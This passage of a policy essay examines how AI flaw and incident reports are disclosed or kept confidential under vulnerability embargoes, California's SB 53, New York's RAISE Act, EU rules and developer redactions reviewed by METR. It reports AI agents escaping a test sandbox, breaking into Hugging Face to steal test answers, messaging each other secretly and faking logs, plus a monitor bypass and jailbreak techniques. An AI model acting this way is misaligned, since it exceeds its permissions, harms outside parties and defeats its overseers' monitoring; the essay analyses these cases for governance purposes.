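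*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI developers should borrow from this system. It proposes standard forms for reporting flaws in AI models, disclosure programmes that protect outside researchers from legal action, and a shared way to send a report to every developer it affects. These proposals would solve real problems, but they don't settle when a report should become public.

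An early case shows why the usual 90-day deadline for software suits AI models badly. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, eventually began printing text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. OpenAI could block that request, but the model had still memorised the data, and a different request might extract it. The researchers distinguished between stopping one attack and fixing the underlying vulnerability.

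A flaw may also affect many developers at once. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that odd strings of characters, found by experimenting on freely downloadable models, could get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. If the finder waits for every developer to respond, disclosure is delayed until the slowest one does. For a downloadable model, the embargo might never end, because the developer can't change the copies that people already have.

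The closest software precedent is probably Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of processor design flaws that affected most of the industry and were hard to repair. Project Zero made an exception to its disclosure deadline for them. The companies involved kept the flaws secret for about seven months, until speculation forced them to publish in January 2018, six days ahead of schedule.

The analogy fails when the "flaw" is a dangerous capability. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more harmful, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but neither makes the explanation safe to publish. As with Fouchier's paper, no equivalent of a software patch will end the need to keep the transcript secret.

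Developers also expect more patience from others than they offer. Anthropic asks people who find flaws in its systems not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company confirms in writing, and its posted rules set no deadline. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* provides a separate form for universal jailbreaks, in this case techniques that consistently get past a model's safeguards on questions about biological threats. There are good reasons not to publish a working jailbreak of that kind after 30 days, but they don't justify silence about its existence, which Project Zero would reveal within a week.

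When there is no fix date to tie disclosure to, reports can be published on a regular schedule instead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that independent evaluators working inside AI companies publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but it could not postpone the report until it had solved the problems.

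### An end date for pages 33 to 37

The earlier suggestion for the imaginary evaluation report was to release the 5 pages on safeguard weaknesses once the developer had fixed them. If the developer can make these weaknesses harder to exploit but never fully fix them, the embargo could last forever, and the developer would have some influence over when or whether it ended.

The department could instead immediately announce how many weaknesses the testers had found, how serious they were and when it had told the developer. After 90 days it could publish a description of each one, leaving out only the prompts that still worked on any available model. It would have to review the omitted prompts every year, as the US board does with the flaws it keeps secret. Publishing a hash of the full pages at the start would let the member of Parliament check, when the pages were eventually released, that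 nobody had changed them.

The 12 pages of transcripts need a different schedule. A 90-day deadline would release dangerous answers simply because time had passed, so the department could commit to a date for reviewing them but not for releasing them. It could then decide at every review to keep them secret, and unless it had to give its reasons to someone outside the department, the member of Parliament could not tell whether anyone had looked at the transcripts again.

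## What AI laws publish and what they keep confidential

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, contains both kinds of exemption. AI developers must publish some safety documents and may redact a passage only when necessary to protect a listed interest. They must also send other reports to the state, which are exempt from public requests regardless of their content. New York has copied most of this design. The European Union relies mainly on its general rules on access to documents. The US federal government is setting up an incident-reporting process without a new law.

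### Two exemptions in one law

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train "frontier models", which are models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

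Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The exemption is case-by-case because the developer needs a reason for each passage it withholds. It has no public interest test, and the developer is the first to decide what to redact.

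Because the law requires only summaries of the assessments, a developer that leaves out an awkward finding has not redacted anything and does not have to explain the omission. The main limit on such omissions is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Section 22757.13(f) categorically exempts three kinds of report from the California Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and reports from employees who manage those risks. The exemption has no end date.

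Like other exemptions defined by document type, SB 53's exemption for incident reports does not cover related records, such as the emails and logs that officials at California's Office of Emergency Services write about an incident. The office would need another exemption for those, probably the catch-all. The law also does not expressly forbid the office to publish an incident report. It is stricter about internal-use assessments, which only staff with a specific need may see.

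Suppose a large developer had written the imaginary 40-page report about its own model. If it released the model, it would have to publish a summary of the first 6 pages but could keep the transcripts confidential. If only its own staff used the model, it would have to send a summary to the state, normally every three months, and nobody could request a copy. Outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot access, which is a reason to care less about that summary, but even before release a model can escape its developer's control or be stolen.

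### What "may contain" concedes

California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any new limit on public access with findings about the interest the limit protects and why that interest needs protection. In SB 53, the legislature found that the three kinds of report "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or could compromise the response to an incident.

The word "may" in the finding implies that some of these reports contain nothing dangerous. The finding also gives no reason to withhold the harmless parts of a report that does contain something dangerous. On its own, it would support SB 53's rule for published documents, which is to remove the dangerous passages and release the rest. The concern about incident response also lasts only until the response ends.

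An incident report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A report that short would rarely help an attacker. A legislature might still exempt all incident reports from disclosure because officials could overlook a hazardous biological detail, but such details would mostly be in whatever else the developer chose to add.

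Candour is therefore the better argument for the exemption, because a developer might add less if the public could read it, though the legislature did not mention candour in its finding.

### New York's version

As amended, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's redaction rule almost word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's Freedom of Information Law. It doesn't exempt employee reports, because it creates no channel for them.

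New York's exemption also applies to copies of a report that the responsible office sends to other government bodies in the state. California lets officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but it exempts the reports only from the Public Records Act. A different statute governs the legislature's records, so the exemption doesn't cover the legislature's copies. Neither state can stop someone from requesting a federal agency's copy under the US Freedom of Information Act.

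The New York text seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts from disclosure internal-use assessments made "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send them to the state is in section 1422. A requester could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them. A judge would probably treat this as a mistake, though New York courts read exemptions narrowly.

New York's records law already allowed agencies to withhold information if its release could endanger someone's life or safety or would substantially injure a company's competitive position. The new class therefore matters most for reports whose release would do neither.

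New York's first annual summary of incidents is due in 2028, a year after California's. It could be more useful, because the office may add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. California's summary need only contain "anonymized and aggregated information". Both states bar from these summaries anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

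Illinois has followed with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the Illinois framework as similar to California's. Similar frameworks can still give the public different rights to see what developers report, as New York's changes show.

### Europe's general rules

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, to protect interests such as trade secrets, investigations and public security. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and applies Article 78 to the information they hand over.

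A journalist can still ask the Commission for a report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. The public interest could override a refusal based on harm to commercial interests or to an investigation, but not one based on harm to public security. If only part of the report was sensitive, the Commission would have to release the rest.

The Commission might argue for a general presumption of harm, like the one EU courts accepted for state-aid files, and the Article 78 duty would support that argument. But a 2020 Court of Justice ruling on medicines weighs against it. The court rejected a manufacturer's claim that the European Medicines Agency had to presume a clinical study report confidential. The company had to identify the sensitive passages and explain how releasing them would harm it.

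EU courts have applied the regulation to one AI project. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, requested documents about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded attempt to detect lies from travellers' faces. In 2021 the General Court annulled parts of the funding agency's refusal, including for material on general legal and ethical questions, but let the agency withhold details of the consortium's own tools. Breyer appealed for wider access and lost in 2023. The result resembles partial release of the 40-page report, although here the court was protecting commercial interests.

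Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to make a first report within 2 days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 days of a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days of a death, and 15 days of other serious harm. They also agree to give the AI Office full reports on their models, but they publish only summaries, and only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

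| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | Frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, with justified redactions | The same | Under the code, summaries where necessary to address systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 2 to 15 days under the code |
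| Can the public request the report? | No | No | Yes, subject to harm and sometimes public interest tests |
| Official summary of incidents | Every year from 2027 | Every year from 2028 | Article 55 requires none |

Europe therefore gives its regulator more information than California does, and gives the public a better chance of obtaining it. That chance may still be small, because a requester would have to know that a report existed, then wait for the Commission's decision and perhaps a court's.

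### Washington's reporting process

US federal law has no general requirement that companies disclose dangerous behaviour by their AI models, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). One pending bill would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

Securities rules already require publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident to the public within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A company may leave out technical details that would impede its response, and the US Attorney General can delay the disclosure if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Publication is therefore the default under these rules, whereas SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential by default. However, the securities rules don't require companies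 to disclose alarming incidents that aren't material to investors.

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began building a wider process in October 2026. An Anthropic model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that this prompted the task force's first action. The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026).

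Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. Three federal agencies later published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. They also cover near misses, which create a foreseeable risk of such an incident.

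Without a new statute, the Freedom of Information Act would apply to reports that reach federal agencies. An agency could withhold confidential business information under Exemption 4. It could also try to withhold reports under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, if Congress renews it. An account of how a model defeated a security control might fit that law's definitions, but a report about stray visa forms probably would not.

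Congress could model a categorical exemption on the 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which exempts companies' reports from records requests and restricts regulators' use of them in enforcement. The administration's record gives little reason to expect voluntary openness. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration completed its framework for testing models in August but did not publish it.

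### Does secrecy make companies more candid?

Hoefer explains that a company might hold back because a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts that make a report useful: what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, is selective about who should be told. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notice to "the right sets of actors".

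Some evidence for confidentiality comes from Danish air traffic control. Before 2001, controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment and publicity, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Parliament then made reporting compulsory, gave people who reported protection from punishment, and made it an offence to breach a report's confidentiality. According to Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year.

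An increase that large is hard to dismiss, but three things changed at once, so the figures don't show how many controllers would have reported if Parliament had only removed the threat of punishment. The reform also protected individual workers, who could lose a licence or a job, rather than large companies with lawyers.

Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to a public, searchable database. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Its success is evidence for concealing who made a mistake and limiting the punishment, but not for keeping the incident itself secret.

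After a serious aviation accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings and names the airline. It withholds cockpit voice recordings but can publish the relevant parts of the transcript, and the law bars people from using the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The public thus learns more about aviation disasters than about minor events. SB 53 does almost the opposite, because it requires developers to report only the gravest incidents and exempts every report from public-records law.

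Keeping reports confidential doesn't guarantee that people will file them. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events in which Medicare patients were harmed. When staff didn't report an event, it was usually because they didn't think it was the kind they had to report. A clearer definition of reportable events might have helped more than a stronger promise of confidentiality.

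Keeping incident reports confidential can hide dangers, as it did with medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration publishes manufacturers' reports of injuries and malfunctions, but for years it let some companies file summaries that the public could not see. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the agency had received at least 1.1 million of these hidden reports since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database contained nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked the public figures would have been badly misled. The agency ended the programme and released the data.

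None of these systems resembles AI closely enough to settle the question, and no AI reporting system has tested it. But they suggest that fear of punishment discourages reporting at least as much as fear of publicity, and a records exemption offers little protection from punishment. Under SB 53, officials can still pass an incident report to other agencies, and the exemption does not create a privilege that would stop a plaintiff from seeking the company's own files in a lawsuit.

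Recent proposals deal with liability more directly. In November, according to an unnamed official cited by IT之家, the federal task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months because the old standards might discourage them from sharing information. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements for candid, early reports. Both proposals would make reporting less risky for companies without requiring the reports to stay secret. However, a company might escape consequences for serious negligence by reporting it.

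Candour also matters more for voluntary reports than for compulsory ones. A large developer that fails to report an incident in California faces a penalty of up to $1 million, but secrecy may still influence how much detail it provides and how it handles borderline cases. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Lawmakers could then promise confidentiality for voluntary reports of near misses without extending it to every report of a disaster.

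### The breach of Hugging Face

The first large test of SB 53 did not involve its records exemption. In mid-2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test used a software flaw to reach the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the test answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

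At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He is plainly right under most of SB 53's definition. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody has alleged casualties or damage on the scale required for catastrophic harm.

It is less clear whether the remaining part of the definition applies. That part covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Faking logs looks like this kind of deception, and a cybersecurity test is not obviously designed to elicit it. Officials could reasonably doubt that the deception demonstrated such a risk, although 700 agents attacking another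 company is a strong reason to think it did. OpenAI has since called for lawmakers to strengthen SB 53.

According to GovAI, the EU's rules worked better in that OpenAI notified European authorities. The EU's code of practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately from deaths and injuries, which may explain the difference. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation, nor does it require developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry.

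The public learned about the breach from OpenAI and from outside investigators it let in. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined activity from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Voluntary disclosure therefore told the public much less about the company than about the agents. Outside auditors may eventually fill part of that gap. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire some by 31 December.

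Other incidents became public in similar ways. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. GovAI finds that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI developers and the companies their agents breached, not through mandatory reporting.

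### Annual summaries of very few incidents

Even if a developer files a report in California, the public will see it only as part of an annual summary, the first of which is due from January 2027. Aggregation works well for pilots' reports because NASA receives enough of them to show which problems recur without exposing anyone. California will probably receive fewer, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and SB 53's definition of a reportable incident covers few of the things that go wrong.

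If the summary recorded two loss-of-control incidents, a legislator could not tell whether one developer was responsible for both, or whether that developer had fixed the cause. If the office added the month and the type of model to the anonymous summary, reporters could probably identify the company. The US agency that runs Medicare deals with the same problem by suppressing counts below 11 in patient data, but a rule like that would leave California's summary almost blank.

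A summary that recorded no incidents would be even harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that incidents like the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, or that developers had not reported incidents they should have. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Readers will not be able to tell from the annual summary unless the office also explains how it checks compliance.

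Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, and this is a poor result by that standard. The legislature can obtain more than the public because the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may send it individual reports. But they do not have to, and a legislator who does not know about an incident cannot ask for its report.

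GovAI recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would warn officials earlier and make the summaries more informative, since a summary of 200 events could show which safeguards keep failing without identifying any one company. Individual reports would still be exempt from disclosure. If California lowered its threshold and changed nothing else, officials would normally learn of a breach like the one at Hugging Face within 15 days, but the public would still have to wait for the developer, the victim or an outside researcher to disclose it.

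## Redactions by AI developers and outside checks on them

Under SB 53, a developer makes the first decision about what to redact from its safety documents. It has even more freedom over material that no law requires it to publish. Developers release system cards with their models, and some also publish risk reports assessing how likely their models are to contribute to a catastrophe. These documents can run to hundreds of pages, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in a September 2026 essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) took this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete, in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

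### Mixed motives for one redaction

Suppose the developer had written the imaginary 40-page report about its own model, and page 35 gave a prompt that got past the safeguards. Publishing the prompt would help attackers. If the page also traced the weakness to the developer's training methods, publishing it would help competitors too. If staff had known about the weakness before release, the page would embarrass the developer. The developer could truthfully cite danger or trade secrets as its reason for removing the page, and readers could not tell whether embarrassment had influenced the decision.

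A government department has the same conflict of interest, but someone who requests its records can appeal redactions to a regulator or a court. Nobody has a right to appeal redactions in a risk report that a company publishes voluntarily.

A developer can also avoid redactions by writing less, as with the summaries that SB 53 requires. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company announcing that outside testers found no dangerous increase in what people could do with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Companies almost never include the test procedure in such announcements or explain why they set the danger threshold where they did.

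### What Anthropic removed from two reports

The best-documented redactions are in two Anthropic reports on sabotage, which here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own, such as hiding flaws in code or spoiling safety research. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and concludes that the risk is very low but not fully negligible. The second report covers Claude Opus 4.6 and reaches a similar conclusion.

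Anthropic asked METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face breach, to review both reports and comment on the redactions. The table draws on METR's two reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| | Pilot report, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What Anthropic removed** | Details of how it filters training data, trains models and changes them between generations, and the status of internal research | Five passages |
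| **Reasons it gave** | Risk of misuse, and commercial sensitivity | "Intellectual property protection" for four passages, "public safety reasons" for one |
| **What readers see** | A mark at each redaction | A footnote at each redaction |
| **METR's view** | Justified on balance | Publication would cost Anthropic something and add little to public understanding, though it could release part of one passage |

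METR assessed the redactions on four criteria: what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions reasonably balanced the company's interests against society's interest in transparency, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. The second criterion resembles a harm test, and the third resembles a public interest test. The fourth is especially useful to readers because it helps them judge whether the missing text might change their minds.

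METR also checked the labels, which readers must rely on because they can't see the redacted passages. It had two small corrections. One of the four passages that Anthropic had removed to protect intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security.

In one case the review got readers a little more information. METR had relied on withheld evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and recommended that Anthropic summarise that evidence. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, but it did not include the number.

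### What METR could and could not check

For the pilot, METR read the full and redacted versions of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. It also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm.

One of these concerned the model's written reasoning, which staff and automated monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its intentions. Anthropic at first indicated that this had happened only to a negligible extent. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the extent might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A rule about permitted redactions would not have exposed this mistake, because Anthropic had not known about it.

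METR could not directly verify the effective-compute estimates. To look for misrepresentations, it asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, which METR was not allowed to publish.

Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. This led to no changes in 2025. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. At that stage Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review, but METR could tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

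### Omissions that leave no mark

METR assessed the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, but it did not assess whether the report should have included other information that Anthropic had shared with it privately. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic had also found problems with the method of a test of covert sabotage. Both facts became public because METR mentioned them in its review.

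In a more serious case, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five at first said this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then wrote in a February 2026 risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finished in April, calls that statement inaccurate. Anthropic had told METR privately that one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR expected the company to correct the report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. The report had no redactions for METR to assess, so a reviewer who checked only for unjustified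 redactions would have passed it.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, had a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

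The public sentence matched the central estimate but omitted an uncertainty that might have alarmed readers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### More access, more redactions

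Anthropic has since given outsiders deeper access. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic promised in its April 2026 policy to publish risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to provide private versions to external reviewers. They also call the arrangements for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the same month, the most cooperative they could observe, although key sections of its risk report were redacted. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic said it still could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

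By then, METR had spent most of an 11-week study at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It reviewed data on released and unreleased models and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

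METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

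Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is both commercial and safety-related. Amodei argues that AI is advancing too fast to manage safely, so on that view a trade secret that would help a rival catch up is also hazardous information. The argument may be sincere, but it would justify redacting almost anything useful about how the company builds its models.

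In March, the redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. By November, redactions covered most of METR's best evidence. Anthropic may not have become more secretive, since the November study dealt with more sensitive data from the start. But the change suggests that deeper access improves the evaluator's judgement more than the public's ability to check it.

Other companies have negotiated similar control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant power over what outside evaluators publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI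 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### Four proposed procedures

Amodei's September essay proposed limits on what a company may redact from an evaluator's report. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the company could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but it could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Amodei went further in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for future legislation.

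The ban on hiding unfavourable findings is valuable but easy to get around. A bad finding about a model will often reveal something about how the company trained or protected it, so the company could call the finding "commercially sensitive", a ground that sets no minimum level of harm. As of November, Anthropic's agreement with METR let the company redact any nonpublic information, not just information covered by the four grounds. The study had begun before Amodei wrote the essay, so later agreements may allow less redaction.

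Charnock and colleagues set out a fuller procedure for evaluators who work inside a company:

1. The evaluator shows the company a draft.
2. The company has a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions on narrow grounds.
3. The evaluator keeps control of the text and states whether any redaction is material to the conclusions.
4. The evaluator publishes the report, and the company publishes a response to its recommendations.

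The public could see nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the supporting evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend the detailed report and want guarantees that companies cannot block publication. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings but not conceal the review's purpose and dates. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but a company would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were bad.

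If the company ignores a serious problem, the evaluator could take it to a senior safety official there, then to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. The government would receive a largely unredacted report. This route is for unresolved dangers, so it would help with a disputed redaction only if the redaction concealed such a danger.

Companies have tried parts of this arrangement. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found that changing one setting made an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely. METR was able to publish that detail. Its later *Frontier Risk Report* covered four companies and did not need their approval, but it left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

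*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for researchers with four levels of disclosure. Its procedure for hazardous information includes a five-part template, a named committee and a date for re-evaluating the decision. The date matters because the reason for secrecy can expire, as it can for entries in a classification guide.

Navaie also looked for outside checks in a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment. None of the papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, so it suggests only that such checks are uncommon.

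Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to have researchers list each safety claim in a paper, along with the evidence needed to check it, and put the claim in one of three tiers. In the public tier, researchers release enough for anyone to repeat the test. In the controlled tier, a confidential panel or approved auditors see the evidence, much as vetted scientists see the redesigned protein sequences, and the public gets a summary, the reasons for each redaction and a statement of what the reviewers examined. The restricted tier is for evidence that researchers cannot show even in confidence. They must explain why, and they may not use the claim to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

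| | Who decides what to withhold | What the public learns about it | Who can challenge it | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports** | Anthropic | Where the redactions are, the reasons, and whether METR thinks they matter | METR, by commenting in public | Yes, since 2025 |
| **Amodei's limits** | The company, on four grounds | Depends on the agreement; METR may currently disclose that redactions exist and whether they matter | The evaluator, if the agreement includes the limits | Proposed in September 2026; not in METR's November terms |
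| **Charnock and colleagues** | The company, on narrow grounds; the evaluator controls the rest | Whether redactions are material | The evaluator; dangers can go to the board or a government | In part, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| **Navaie** | A named committee | Depends on the level of the ladder | The decision comes up again on a set date | No, apart from a trial of the code's scoring system on eight papers |
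| **Vishwarupe and colleagues** | The authors choose a tier | The reasons for secrecy and, in the controlled tier, what reviewers saw | Conference reviewers and the panel, who can require more openness | No |

None of these procedures gives an ordinary reader a right of appeal. If the member of Parliament suspected that the developer had removed page 35 to avoid embarrassment, she could only hope that an evaluator had read the page and was free to comment on it. An evaluator who depends on the company for access may be reluctant to challenge the redaction, although METR has published fairly blunt criticism.

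The NeurIPS proposal partly avoids this problem by limiting what a developer can conclude from evidence that no outsider has checked. If the developer let a confidential panel read the 12 pages of transcripts, it could present its conclusion about biological weapons as strong but qualified evidence. If it showed the transcripts to nobody, it could describe the test but could not conclude that the model was safe enough to release. A conference can enforce this rule only for the papers it accepts, and developers publish most system cards and risk reports on their own websites. A regulator could apply the same rule to those documents.

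## What each way costs in errors, delay and accountability

Anyone deciding what to withhold may release something dangerous, or withhold something harmless that the public could have used. This applies whether a developer redacts a page, an agency closes a whole report or a journal cuts a method from a paper. Categorical exemptions guard against dangerous releases, while case-by-case review should reduce needless withholding, though it takes time and money.

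The choice between categorical and case-by-case exemptions is a version of an older question about how precise laws should be. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, with standards, whose content a judge or official supplies afterwards. In these terms, a categorical exemption is a rule and a case-by-case exemption is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work each time someone applies them, so a rule is more likely to be worth writing if it will govern many similar cases.

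### A simple cost model

Kaplow wrote about laws in general. Comparing the two kinds of exemption for dangerous records takes six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of records in the class that are hazardous | Varies |
| H | Harm from releasing one hazardous record | 1,000 |
| B | Public value of releasing one harmless record | 10 |
| a | Share of hazardous records that reviewers release by mistake | 0.02 |
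| b | Share of harmless records that reviewers withhold by mistake | 0.3 |
| c | Cost of reviewing one record | 1 |

The example values are invented, and the units don't matter as long as H, B and c share them.

If a department withholds the whole class, it releases nothing hazardous but loses the value of every harmless record. The average cost per record is:

(1 − p)B

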